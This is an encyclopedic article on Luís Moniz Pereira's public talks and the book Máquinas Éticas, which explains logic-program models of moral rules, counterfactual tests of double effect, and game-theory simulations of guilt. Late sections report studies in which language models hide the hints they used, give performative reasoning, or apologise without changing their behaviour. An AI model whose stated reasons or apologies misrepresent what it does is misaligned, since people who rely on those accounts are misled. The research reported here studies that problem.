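# Luís Moniz Pereira's Portuguese talks and interviews on ethical machines (Máquinas Éticas)

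## The speaker, the book and the record of talks and interviews

Luís Moniz Pereira is a Portuguese computer scientist, an emeritus professor at NOVA University Lisbon and one of the founders of logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. Since about the mid-2000s he has worked on machine ethics, the study of how people should design, deploy and treat machines that act on their own, and of what such machines would need to behave morally. He has presented the subject to the Portuguese public in lectures, press interviews, broadcasts and *Máquinas Éticas* ("Ethical Machines", 2020), a dialogue he wrote with António Barata Lopes, a secondary-school philosophy teacher and novelist. Pereira's two main claims in this work are that autonomous machines need morals and that society has to decide who gains from the machines.

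### From logic programming to machine ethics

Pereira trained as an electrical engineer in Lisbon, took a doctorate in cybernetics at Brunel University in 1974 and held a research fellowship in Edinburgh, according to a profile the Algarve newspaper Barlavento ran before a talk in 2019. In 1977 he, David Warren and Fernando Pereira published a comparison of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, with the older language Lisp.

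Pereira founded the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence (APPIA) and was its first president, but sources differ by a year on when he founded it. He gave 1983 in the interview that Morais (2015) conducted for the magazine *GQ Portugal*, and the Academia Europaea's curriculum vitae, *Luís Moniz Pereira*, has the same date. The biographical note for his talk *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (2021) at Universidade Portucalense in Porto has 1984. By his account to Morais, he set up the country's first AI research centre at NOVA in 1984, so the later date may come from confusing the two events. The Portuguese prime minister gave him the National Medal of Scientific Merit in 2019.

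Pereira was explaining AI to the public before he began his work on morals. In *Não há um movimento terrorista gerido por computadores*, an interview with Curto (2005) for the Sunday supplement of the daily *Público*, he described AI as both a science of intelligence and a way of engineering intelligent artefacts. In 2011 he and his student Ari Saptawijaya published a chapter on modelling morality with logic programs. In March 2016 he published two books within days of each other: the technical *Programming Machine Ethics*, again with Saptawijaya, and *A Máquina Iluminada* ("The Enlightened Machine"), a book for general readers that Lopes helped with.

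### What the terms mean

On his slides, Pereira separates machine ethics, the broad field, from machine morality, the narrower question of which moral capacities a robot should have and how to build each one. In computational morality (*moral computacional*), researchers study moral rules and judgments by writing them as programs they can run and test. *As máquinas estão cada vez mais humanas* (2016), an interview and article about *A Máquina Iluminada* in the newspaper Expresso, uses the term more loosely, for the work of defining and steadily improving a code of conduct for artificial agents.

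Pereira wants programs because, as he told Expresso, building something that has a mental ability proves that one understands it. He said that adults act ethically without knowing very well how their ethics works, much as children speak before they know any grammar. Anyone who tries to program a moral rule has to spell out what people ordinarily leave vague, so the attempt should teach something about human morals even if the machine turns out poorly. The subtitle of *Máquinas Éticas*, which translates as "from the morals of the machine to moral machinery", refers to the same idea. In *On Morals for Machines and The Machinery of Morals*, the printed version of a lecture in the Algarve town of Loulé, Pereira (2019) explained that moral rules are mechanisms which societies adopt, and that when people understand a mechanism well, they are close to being able to put it into a machine. Later in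 the lecture he conceded that people do not yet know their own morals exactly enough to program them.

He divides the field into two realms. The individual realm concerns how one agent reasons about right and wrong. The agent has to identify its possible actions, compare their consequences and side effects, and sometimes consider what would have happened had it chosen differently. Pereira studies this with logic programming. The collective realm concerns how cooperation and norms arise in a population of agents, some of which will try to benefit without contributing. He studies this with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread or die out according to the payoffs they earn. As Pereira explains in *Da maquinaria da moral à moral da máquina*, an essay based on the book, he studied certain cognitive abilities to see afterwards whether they promoted cooperation among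 programs living together. In the Loulé lecture he went further, denying that a person alone on an island would need morality at all.

### How *Máquinas Éticas* was made

Most of Pereira's work on these matters was in English and spread across papers, presentations and interviews. In *Machine Ethics*, the English edition of the book, Pereira and Lopes recount that Pereira gave Lopes his large and still growing digital collection and complete freedom to choose and arrange the contents. Lopes was to frame the questions a reader might ask, with their philosophical and historical background, and find the answers in Pereira's publications and lectures. This division of work became less clear over three years of conversation. In the preface, they credit Pereira with the technical content and the whole conceptual treatment of AI, and both men with the questions, the philosophical and social reflections,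 and all the speculation about the future.

So a forecast about work or wealth in *Máquinas Éticas* is as much Lopes's as Pereira's, whereas the same forecast in an interview is Pereira's alone. The book also draws on the talks. Its preface lists the Loulé notebook first among the works it is based on, and sentences from the lecture, such as the remark that there is no fixed, frozen morality, reappear almost unchanged in the opening chapter. A claim that appears in the book, a lecture and two interviews is usually one argument restated, and the repetition adds no evidence for it.

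Pereira and Lopes sort the twenty chapters into four parts:

- Chapters 1–3 deal with artificial intelligence and the autonomy of machines.
- Chapters 4–9 deal with social impacts.
- Chapters 10–16, the longest part, deal with computational morality.
- Chapters 17–20 speculate about the future of AI, relations of power and the structural problems of the digital revolution.

The book does not separate its subjects strictly. Chapter 4 argues at length that autonomous machines are possible, and chapter 17 returns to simulations of cooperation. Two forewords precede the dialogue. In the second, the scientist João Caraça quotes his father, the mathematician Bento de Jesus Caraça, who wrote in 1939 that the evils lie in the unequal distribution of what the machine produces, not in the machine. Pereira says much the same in his interviews.

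NOVA.FCT Editorial published the Portuguese text in 2020, and Springer published the English edition, *Machine Ethics*, in January of that year. Pereira (2021), in *Convite para a apresentação do livro "Máquinas Éticas"*, invited colleagues to a public presentation of the book at the NOVA rectorate in Lisbon on 27 October 2021. He and Lopes wrote the book for lay readers. In a description of it that Pereira later appended to a set of slides, they mention Portuguese-language books on AI and the mind by Pedro Domingos, António Damásio and Arlindo Oliveira, and note that none had taken up computational morality.

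The first review of the book was favourable. Pereira circulated it on the Portuguese AI association's mailing list in August 2020, in APPIA's *First review of our recent book "Machine Ethics"* (2020), and reported that the journal *Prometheus* had accepted it. In *Pereira book review* (2020), Jeffrey White, a philosopher at the University of Twente, recommends the book to students of machine ethics and to policy makers. He sees its main promise in simulations that could show where a society's present rules are leading it. He also has reservations. He finds "surprisingly little mention" of the computer programs on which the argument rests, calls the later chapters increasingly controversial, and thinks the authors missed the point that religions are themselves technologies for steering people towards a common good. The first complaint matters most, because a reader who has only the dialogue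 must take the research results on trust. White already knew Pereira's work, having co-edited *Rethinking Machine Ethics in the Age of Ubiquitous Technology* (2015), which contains two chapters that Pereira co-wrote. He praises the book as an informed colleague and does not set out to test its social forecasts.

### Talks, interviews and broadcasts

The public record covers twenty years but is uneven. Some interviews are available in full on Pereira's own site. FCT NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence without ethics?* (2018) gives only a short notice of an interview that Expresso printed in April 2018. The notice includes his warning about the "malicious use of AI" and his call for ethics in the European Union's AI plans. The press has also cut his answers heavily. In *colaboração imprensa Notícias Magazine*, Pereira (2022) told colleagues that the journalist had used only a small part of what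 he wrote, and he attached the whole interview.

Broadcasts are harder to use, and the written descriptions of two of them are not evidence of Pereira's views. The description of POD Pensar's *Inteligência artificial nas escolas* (2024), a podcast episode from the consumer organisation DECO PROteste, lists the questions for discussion and the two guests. *In the Media* (2025), a notice from the research institute INESC-ID about a television debate on the public broadcaster RTP, reports what the institute's own two researchers said and names Pereira as the third guest.

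| Date | Outlet or host | Form | Theme | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2005 | *Pública* (*Público*) | Interview by Curto | What AI is | Text |
| 3 August 2015 | *GQ Portugal* | Interview by Morais | Misuse of AI, autonomous weapons, software with ethics | Text |
| 12 March 2016 | Expresso | Interview and article | *A Máquina Iluminada*, moral rules for machines | Text |
| 28 April 2018 | Expresso, "Futuro do Futuro" series | Interview | Malicious use of AI, European policy | Notice by FCT NOVA |
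| 8 November 2018 | *Visão* | Interview by Rui Antunes | Autonomy, jobs, inequality | Text, in Portuguese and English |
| 21 February 2019 | Loulé town council | Talk | Machine morals and their social effects | Slides and full text |
| 15 May 2019 | Culturgest, Lisbon | Conference session with booklet | Why machines need ethics | Text of his essay |
| 25 March 2021 | Universidade Portucalense, Porto | Online talk | *Máquinas Éticas* | Video (114 minutes), slides |
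| 16 April 2021 | Lions Clube de Guimarães | Talk | *Máquinas Éticas* | Video (130 minutes), slides |
| January 2022 | *Notícias Magazine* | Written interview, used in part | Morality of AI systems | Article and full answers |
| June 2023 | *Ensino Magazine* | Interview | Artificial intelligence | Text |
| 27 September 2024 | POD Pensar | Podcast | AI in schools | Audio |
| November 2025 | RTP, *Sociedade Civil* | Television debate | Critical thinking in the age of AI | Video |

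The Culturgest essay, in the Lisbon arts centre's booklet *Inteligência Artificial*, announced *Máquinas Éticas* as forthcoming and shares whole paragraphs with the book's preface. The academic journal *AI & Society* printed a translation of the *Visão* interview, Pereira's *A machine is cheaper than a human for the same task*.

His tone darkened between 2016 and 2018. He told *Expresso* that people and machines would evolve together in symbiosis. When Antunes (2018) interviewed him for the newsmagazine *Visão*, he still expected symbiosis, but he also predicted a caste society in which the upper castes would use robots to put down revolts. Some of the change probably comes from the questions, since *Expresso* asked about a philosophical book, while Antunes asked directly whether machines would take people's jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor.

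### The order of the Guimarães talk

The talk to the Lions Clube de Guimarães is the best documented of the later ones. Pereira spoke in Portuguese from English slides, *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (2021), which follow the slides of the Loulé lecture almost point for point. The Loulé text is therefore a fair guide to how he explains the slides, though not a transcript of what he said in Guimarães.

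The slides begin with a diagram he calls a carousel, which has the question of what to do at its centre. Around that question are ethical use, human values, legislation, technical issues, social impacts and the machine's own ethical autonomy. He then argues that machines should be given ethics because they are becoming more autonomous, they act in groups, and they already form populations that include people. One slide sets out the two realms.

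He then turns to work, arguing that professional codes of ethics cannot settle questions of unemployment and the distribution of wealth. A slide on the loss of jobs leads to one on castes. He worries about the power people give to simple statistical systems that cannot explain their decisions, for instance on job applications, medical assessments or criminal sentences, and dismisses the fear that machines will overpower humanity as a distraction. The slides on delegation extend his concern to machines that carry out orders. "We were just following orders" was no defence at Nuremberg, and he wants autonomous systems to be able to question their orders.

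Next he concedes how little anyone knows about human morals. He advises starting with norms that are already well defined in a particular setting, such as a hospital, a library or a trading floor, and warns that rival manufacturers may build machines with incompatible morals. Late in the slides he turns to law, calling for a new social contract and for national AI-ethics bodies modelled on those for bioethics. He then proposes a tax on robots and, above all, on software that replaces human workers. On the closing slide he asks who will benefit most from AI.

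Almost none of this draws on his experiments. He says in the abstract that the talk is about the "non-technical issues", and he puts the research on guilt and on counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different) in appendices after the conclusions.

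## How one machine could reason about right and wrong

In *Should I kill or rather not?*, an English text he put together from three interviews with German and Portuguese publications, Pereira (2018) describes a nursing home robot that helps residents eat and wash, and hands out their medicine. A resident with a terrible headache asks it for painkillers, but the robot may give out pills only with a doctor's approval, and no doctor is available. Pereira points out that how people program the robot determines whether it lets the resident suffer or makes an exception. In 2015 he had already told Morais that Portugal could pioneer retirement homes where empathetic robots with moral discernment would support the residents.

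### From house rules to a general morality

Pereira advises starting from well-defined norms, which in the nursing home are the home's own rules. Staff can state these rules, so a programmer can begin without first settling what morality is. In his essay based on the book, Pereira proposes automating such norms and their exceptions, then gradually widening the range of situations a machine can handle. He admits that the most detailed and widely accepted norms are probably those of war, so a norm can be easy to program without being especially good.

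House rules will eventually fail to cover a case, as they do with the headache. Pereira told Antunes that programmers could then supply a moral base, a set of general rules, and configure it for each culture. The robot would also have to be able to revise its morals as situations unfold. In the nursing home, the base might include relieving pain and avoiding harm, while a family's say over a resident's treatment would vary by culture.

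Revising is the hardest part, and Pereira's demonstration does not include it. In a simulation he describes in the 2018 text, a robot knight has to rescue a princess by crossing one of two bridges. A ninja guards one and a giant spider guards the other. The robot has a 70% chance of surviving a fight with the ninja and a 30% chance with the spider. Told to choose the safer way, it kills the ninja, and the princess rejects it for killing a human. Given a "Gandhi" rule against killing humans, it judges the spider too dangerous and stays away, which angers her. When it follows a knight's rule to save her at any cost, it fights the spider and dies. In the last version, ninjas of unequal strength guard the bridges, and the princess calls the robot a murderer after it kills the weaker one.

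According to a footnote in Pereira's essay, the user supplies each new moral rule, and a new rule sometimes overrides an older one that contradicts it. So the simulation shows a machine reasoning correctly with moral rules that the user has changed, but not working out from experience what to change.

### The robot's rules as a program

Pereira gives no code for the nursing-home robot, but three lines of a logic program are enough for the home's policy. The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and":

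```
give_pill ← asks_for_pill, approved
approved  ← doctor_approves
refuse    ← asks_for_pill, not approved
```

The resident asks, so the computer has the fact `asks_for_pill`. It has no fact or rule from which to derive `doctor_approves`, so it treats `approved` as false and derives `refuse`. This convention, that whatever the computer cannot derive counts as false, makes it easy to add exceptions. Suppose the home's doctors agree in advance on a list of mild painkillers:

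```
approved ← no_doctor_reachable, on_safe_list, not recent_dose
```

The computer now derives `give_pill`. If a nurse records that the resident took a dose an hour ago, the computer withdraws that conclusion and derives `refuse` again. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them, whereas in classical logic it can never remove them. People reason non-monotonically about rules and exceptions all the time.

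Programs of this kind can also reason backwards from an observation to its explanation, which is called abduction. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a closed library. It may be closed because it is the weekend, or because it is a weekday and the librarians are on strike or builders are renovating. If the city allows renovation only at weekends, the programmer adds an integrity constraint, which specifies a combination the program must never accept. Here, the constraint rules out renovation on a weekday as an explanation.

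Constraints can also express moral prohibitions. In *Modeling morality using logic programming*, a chapter of *Programming Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) combined these with preferences among the remaining options to model several versions of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to kill one person to save five. But the programmer has to describe each situation in enough detail for the constraint to rule out the forbidden act. Counterfactual reasoning is a more general test.

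### Changing one event in the past

*Counterfactuals in logic programming* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) adapts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's procedure for evaluating counterfactual claims. The adapted version determines only whether a claim holds, without calculating probabilities as Pearl's does.

Suppose the robot refused the painkiller because the resident had taken one in the night, and her daughter wants to know whether that dose made the difference. The claim to check is "if she had not had a recent dose, the robot would have given her the pill". The program needs one more rule, `recent_dose ← night_nurse_gave_pill`, and the computer then takes three steps:

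1. **Explain what happened.** The home's records show a recent dose and a refusal. The hypothesis that the night nurse gave her a pill explains both, so the computer adds it to the program as background.
2. **Change one event.** The computer makes `recent_dose` false and blocks the rule that would make it true again. It leaves everything else alone.
3. **Derive the result.** With no recent dose, no doctor reachable and the pill on the safe list, the computer derives `approved` and then `give_pill`. The claim holds.

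The second step is necessary because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. She did have a recent dose, so without this step any claim beginning "if she had not had one" would be true, however absurd its ending.

The outcome can also depend on which explanation the computer adopts in the first step. In the standard example, lightning strikes a dry forest and the forest burns. If a storm is the whole explanation, the forest would not have burned without the lightning. If someone had also lit a barbecue, it would have burned anyway. Both explanations fit the lightning and the fire. Pereira and Saptawijaya prefer the one with fewer causes and treat the choice as a practical matter, but when a robot has to account for an injury, the choice could determine who gets the blame.

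They built a working prototype, QUALM, which inserts the imagined change between two recorded moments and can cancel it afterwards, so the record of actual events stays intact. Pereira has also studied how agents in a population can use counterfactual thinking to change strategy, but here its purpose is to judge a single action.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that an act may be permissible if harm is a side effect of achieving a good result, but not if the harm is the means of achieving it. Pereira and Saptawijaya turn this distinction into a counterfactual test, which asks whether the good result would still have happened if the harm had not. If it would not have, the harm was a means, and the doctrine forbids the act.

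In the side-track case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The paper describes this case without writing a program for it, but the rules are short:

```
trolley_on_side_track ← divert
five_saved ← trolley_on_side_track
man_hit    ← trolley_on_side_track, man_on_side_track
man_on_side_track
```

If `man_hit` is set to false, the computer still derives `five_saved`, because the trolley has left the main track. The man's death is therefore a side effect, so the doctrine permits diverting the trolley.

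In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path:

```
man_hit         ← push
trolley_stopped ← man_hit
five_saved      ← trolley_stopped
```

In the footbridge case, if `man_hit` is made false, nothing stops the trolley and the five die. The harm was therefore a means of saving them, so the doctrine forbids the push. In both cases the action kills one person and saves five, so a program that only counts deaths cannot tell the cases apart. Pereira suggested such a program in the 2018 text, when he gave "if deaths are unavoidable, kill as few people as possible" as an example of a rule that moral software should never break. On the footbridge, that rule requires the push. A machine with both rules would need an order of priority between them, and the robot knight had the same difficulty.

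Pereira and Saptawijaya (2015), in *Conterfactual in Critical Morality*, work through two wartime cases. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which also ends the war, and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. In the program for terror bombing, the deaths cause the terror that ends the war, so without the deaths the war would continue. In the program for tactical bombing, the war ends whether or not the civilians die. Terror bombing is therefore impermissible under the test and tactical bombing is permissible, which matches the doctrine.

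These verdicts depend heavily on how the programmer describes the causes. Suppose the programmer decides that attacking a civilian target causes terror whether or not anyone dies. Under that one changed rule, the war would have ended even without the deaths, so they count as a side effect and terror bombing passes the test. The computer reasons correctly in both cases, but the programmer settles the moral question by choosing the rule.

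Shared responsibility causes another difficulty. If two allied countries both bomb civilians, each could argue that the war would have ended without its own killings because the other's were enough. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by treating the allies as one agent and asking whether the war would have ended without either country's killings. This gives the right answer, provided someone has recognised that the two acts should be considered together.

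People do not always agree with the doctrine of double effect either. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man standing there. His death is now the means of saving the five, so the doctrine forbids diverting the trolley. Yet 56% of the respondents in one psychology study thought diverting it was permissible, and so do most moral philosophers. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to accommodate this judgment, under which one may act *because* a harm will occur but not *in order that* it occur. Pereira and Saptawijaya represent her view with a further counterfactual about whether a deliberate act put the man on the track. If someone has to push him there first, both doctrines forbid it. Pereira and Saptawijaya say they aim only to show that logic programs can express both doctrines, not to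 defend them or resolve the dilemmas.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

A robot that follows rules can tell the resident that it refused her the pill because no doctor had approved it and she had taken one in the night. A system that had learned from thousands of past requests could report only that people with her profile are usually refused. Pereira objects to such systems on moral grounds, and his slides for the Guimarães talk list explanation, justification and liability as essential to morality.

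Pereira's favourite illustration is the software that some American judges consult when deciding on parole. It compares a prisoner's age, ethnicity, religion and neighbourhood with the records of people who got parole earlier, and puts the prisoner in what he calls a statistical drawer. In the Loulé lecture he argued that this assumes the future will be like the past, and that each new decision then becomes one more case confirming the pattern. He also reported the counterargument that overworked judges decide badly too, especially after lunch.

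A second argument, about safety, is less convincing. He cites a self-driving car in Arizona that entered a junction on a yellow light and crashed into a car turning left. He says that software that learns needs accidents to learn from, and that machines need preventive rules because accidents should not happen. But by his own account the car had followed the rules and failed to allow for drivers who break them. He also says in his slides that a moral robot will sometimes fail out of ignorance and do better after feedback, so his robot would also learn from some of its mistakes.

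Pereira also says that people make 95% of their moral decisions by reflex (he gives no source for the figure) and that most people struggle to explain their reasons. He is therefore asking machines for something that people often cannot provide. A partial answer in his slides is that society can hold people responsible in ways it cannot yet hold algorithms responsible. Even an accurate explanation may not satisfy the resident, who can accept that no doctor approved her pill and still think the rule cruel. But a logic program gives her a stated rule that she can dispute.

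### His claims about AI, checked against 2026

Pereira ranks reasoning in three levels. The lowest is association, such as noticing that headaches and requests for pills go together. The next is hypothesis, which means working out what will happen if the robot gives the pill. The highest is counterfactual, which means working out what would have happened if it had given the pill yesterday. A system that only matches patterns stays on the lowest level. In 2023 he said that ChatGPT was not made for logical problems.

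In 2018 he told Antunes that imagining, arguing and proving mathematical theorems were still absent from AI. He was speaking of the pattern-recognition products then on sale, since logic programs had been proving theorems for decades. He expected more capable AI to arrive, but not from deep learning, and on that point he was wrong. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the language model made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A learned system therefore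 discovered the proof, and software that follows strict logical rules, of the kind Pereira has always favoured, confirmed it.

His forecast for moral software is harder to judge. He told Antunes that it was "a good few decades" away (translated from the Portuguese). Eight years later, AI companies guide their models with written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026. These principles resemble his general moral base, and they came much sooner than he expected. But they are written in ordinary language, and a trained model has to interpret them. Pereira wanted software whose good behaviour programmers could prove, as they can prove that a control program will never let a train take a bend too fast. Nobody has such a proof for moral behaviour, and Pereira asked how anyone could show that a program would decide correctly in every dilemma.

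Part of his complaint about justification is out of date, because language models now readily explain their answers at length. The evidence is mixed on whether these explanations are "faithful", the term researchers use when an explanation gives the real basis of an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in a question, and models frequently used the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The review also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that the reasoning can be "performative", with the model producing further steps after it has already settled on its answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025), however, observed that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right.

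Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. The study used one set of exam questions and only one kind of hint, which was designed to tempt the model into flattering the user, so it provides little evidence about a request for painkillers.

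One test now in use closely resembles Pereira's own method. As *Position* (2026) explains, researchers note which factors a model called decisive, change those factors in the question, and check whether the answer changes as the model's reasoning implies. If a language model ran the nursing-home robot and gave the night-time dose as its reason for refusing, an inspector could delete the dose from the record and ask again. If the robot still refused, the dose was probably not the reason. A logic program does not need this check, because the steps it displays are the steps that produced the answer. *Position* also proposes training models on such tests, which might make their explanations more faithful.

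### Whose morality to program

A common objection to Pereira's project is that there is no accepted morality to put into a machine. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, but people do not agree in that way about morals. Pereira accepts that people disagree. In the 2018 text he asks whether it is better to save a doctor, who may go on to save others, or a young person with a whole life ahead, and says that no simple, universal morality settles the question.

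Pereira replies that morals evolved to hold groups together. He told Antunes that the followers of a religion are kinder to one another than to outsiders, and that humanity has not yet managed to see itself as a single group. If he is right, groups can be expected to disagree, but programmers can still give a machine the norms that a particular group shares. This works well enough in a nursing home, where nearly everyone accepts that doctors should approve medicines. It works less well where groups meet, because a robot configured for one culture may also take on that culture's treatment of outsiders. Knowing why a norm evolved does not tell a programmer whether to include it. Pereira treats that decision as political and says that, whoever makes it, the result has to go into law, which governments and international agreements would enforce.

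The bombing cases also support his view that people learn about their morals by programming them. The doctrine of double effect, as people usually state it, leaves open whether the deaths or the attack itself causes the terror. A programmer has to choose one, and then finds that the verdict depends on the choice. Pereira would like lawmakers to use such programs to try out different moral guidelines for robots on simulated cases before they legislate.

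## How cooperation can arise among machines and people

The nursing-home robot deals with one resident at a time, under one set of house rules. Pereira's collective realm begins when several robots have to work together. He asked Antunes to imagine a team of robots guarding a shopping centre, which would have to coordinate against a theft, a fire or an attack. If two companies supply the robots, their morals may be incompatible. One company might program its robots to share what they see, while the other's are programmed to use that information and give nothing back.

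Pereira warns in his Guimarães slides that machines from different makers need a common morality, or they will "compete outside of ethics". He adds that an important purpose of morality is to detect bad intentions, cheats and free-riders. He expects robots to monitor and enforce norms themselves once they have earned enough trust. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, he makes an exception for machines sent to Mars, which could have their own morals because nobody else lives there.

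In the same article he describes the central problem of cooperation as how to let everyone benefit without giving anyone the chance to abuse the arrangement. Building one well-behaved robot is therefore not enough. If free-riding robots always do better, their makers will sell more of them, and the well-behaved kind will disappear.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two delivery robots from rival makers work in the same building, and each can tell the other which corridors are blocked. The sender loses 1 point for each message, and the receiver gains 2. Game theorists call sending it "cooperating" and staying silent "defecting". The table gives the first robot's score.

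| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| First robot cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| First robot defects | 2 | 0 |

Two robots face a prisoner's dilemma in which each scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and score 0, although each would have scored 1 if both had cooperated.

Classical game theory assumes that players work out their best move. In evolutionary game theory, players already have strategies, and in the version Pereira uses, these spread by social learning. From time to time a player A compares its average payoff, f_A, with the payoff f_B of a randomly chosen player B, and copies B's strategy with probability

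```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))
```

The number β sets how much payoffs affect copying. If β is 0, A copies B half the time, whatever their payoffs. If β is 1, A copies B 73% of the time when B is one point ahead and 27% of the time when B is one point behind. Modellers also let players occasionally switch strategy at random, because otherwise a population where everyone does the same thing could never change.

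If 100 players each play every other player once, a defector averages about 1.02 points more than a cooperator, however many cooperators there are. When β is 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector therefore switches to defecting about 73% of the time, while a defector who looks at a cooperator switches to cooperating about 27% of the time. Cooperation dies out, and the average score falls from 1 to 0.

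Researchers already knew several ways out of this trap, including reputation, repeated meetings and punishment. Pereira wanted to know whether mental abilities such as guilt and counterfactual thinking could also help.

### Guilt as a cost

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave simulated players a counter and a threshold. The counter starts at zero and rises by one each time the player defects, which it treats as wrong. When the counter reaches the threshold, the player loses part of its payoff, γ (gamma), and the counter falls by one. The player may also change from defecting to cooperating. The loss represents an apology or a self-punishment, and the partner gains nothing from it. The idea of a counter comes from an earlier proposal for battlefield robots, in which a robot that accumulates too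 much guilt can no longer use lethal force.

Their main experiments used ten-round matches with the payoffs above and only the two extreme thresholds, so a player felt guilty after its first defection or never. Four kinds of player matter for the result:

- An unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- A plain defector always defects and never pays.
- A guilt-prone agent defects once, pays, and then cooperates.
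- An unreformed player pays for its defections but goes on defecting.

Pereira and his co-authors compared two versions of guilt, which later work calls non-social and social. A player with non-social guilt loses some of its payoff after defecting, whatever its partner does. A player with social guilt loses it only if its partner cooperated, or defected and also showed guilt.

Suppose γ is 1.1 and a guilt-prone agent plays a plain defector for ten rounds. Both defect in the first round and score 0. With non-social guilt, the guilt-prone agent then loses 1.1 points and cooperates for the other nine rounds, losing a point each time, so it ends on −10.1. The defector gains 2 points in each of those nine rounds and ends on 18. With social guilt, the guilt-prone agent sees that its partner shows no guilt, so it loses no points and keeps defecting, and both end on 0.

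| Ten-round match | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-prone agent v. plain defector | −10.1 v. 18 | 0 v. 0 |
| Guilt-prone agent v. guilt-prone agent | 7.9 each | 7.9 each |
| Guilt-prone agent v. unreformed player | −10.1 v. 7 | −10.1 v. 7 |

A lone defector among agents with non-social guilt earns 18 a match, while those agents earn 7.9 from one another, so they start to copy it. If their guilt is social, the defector earns nothing and they have no reason to copy it.

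The simulations gave the same result. In a population of 100 with β at 1, plain defectors took over completely under non-social guilt at all three costs tested (0.5, 1.1 and 10). Under social guilt with a cost of 1.1, the population spent about 67% of the time in the guilt-prone state and about 30% as plain defectors. Since guilt-prone agents cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, players cooperated about 64% of the time overall. Defectors keep coming back because unconditional cooperators do slightly better than guilt-prone agents in a guilt-prone population, so the cooperators can spread and defectors can then exploit them.

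The guilt penalty γ must be neither too small nor too large. An unreformed player earns 18 − 10γ from a guilt-prone agent, while two guilt-prone agents earn 9 − γ each. If γ is below 1, accepting the penalty and continuing to defect is more profitable. If γ is above 9, two guilt-prone agents do worse than two plain defectors, who score 0. Between those limits, guilt-prone agents have the advantage over both kinds of defector, but with all the strategies present they were the most common only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5. This result depends heavily on the payoffs, as the range extended to about 5 when the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost instead of twice. A higher guilt threshold also narrows the range, because players defect more often before they reform.

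In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira summarises this as a need for a modicum of guilt, which is a fair account of the model. He also argues that the simulations support the idea that people evolved guilt because it was useful, and relates this to the Catholic doctrine of original sin. The model shows that guilt can be advantageous under certain conditions, but it cannot show that human guilt arose in this way.

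In the program, guilt is a rule for subtracting a player's points and changing its move. Pereira says he does not mean guilt in the existential or Freudian sense. Because the rule requires no feeling, it can be built into a machine, but a manufacturer could just as easily build a player without it.

Social guilt also works only if players can see each other's guilt. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) added a payoff deduction for showing guilt and for observing it in others. Where everyone meets everyone, this deduction has to be small. By their formula, with the payoffs above and γ at 1.1, guilt-prone agents have the advantage over plain defectors only if the deduction is below about 0.72. Non-social guilt still died out.

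The outcome changed when players met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 players with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated for costs between roughly 1 and 8, as long as the charge was very low. In networks where a few players had many connections, even non-social guilt became common when the benefit of cooperation was high. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters, which protected them from defectors. Pereira advises that an agent should not feel guilty towards those who feel no guilt. These results suggest that his advice is sound for a population that mixes freely, but less necessary where agents mostly deal with the same few partners.

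### Apologies from language models

The 2017 model assumes that an apology is an honest sign of guilt. The Anh Han of Teesside University, one of its authors, has since helped to test how apologies relate to behaviour in language models. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave four language models (Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) the result of a supposed previous round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of the same model each decided whether to apologise, with a message of up to 30 words and a reason from a fixed list. After learning the other's decision, each copy chose its next move. The researchers ran 8,640 games, and in some an apologising model could also offer to take over part of its opponent's penalty.

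The models' apologies predicted their next moves poorly. Claude apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after its opponent had exploited it, but then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. When one side defected and offered compensation with its apology, GPT-5.5 and Gemini went on to mutual cooperation, but Claude and Mistral did not.

Mistral's behaviour resembles that of the unreformed player, except that Mistral could apologise without a penalty. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution against reading such a mismatch as deception, since they observed only words and moves. Their test of compensation was also mild, because the game ended after the next move and the transferred penalties had no further effect on the score. A robot that took another machine's apology as evidence of guilt could still easily make the mistake that ruins guilt-prone agents in the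 simulation.

### Asking what another move would have earned

A player can use counterfactual thinking to improve without copying anyone. After a round, the player considers whether a different move would have earned more if everyone else had acted the same. If so, it tends to switch to that move. The player considers only its own score, whereas the counterfactuals in the previous section were used to judge whether a harm was a means to an end.

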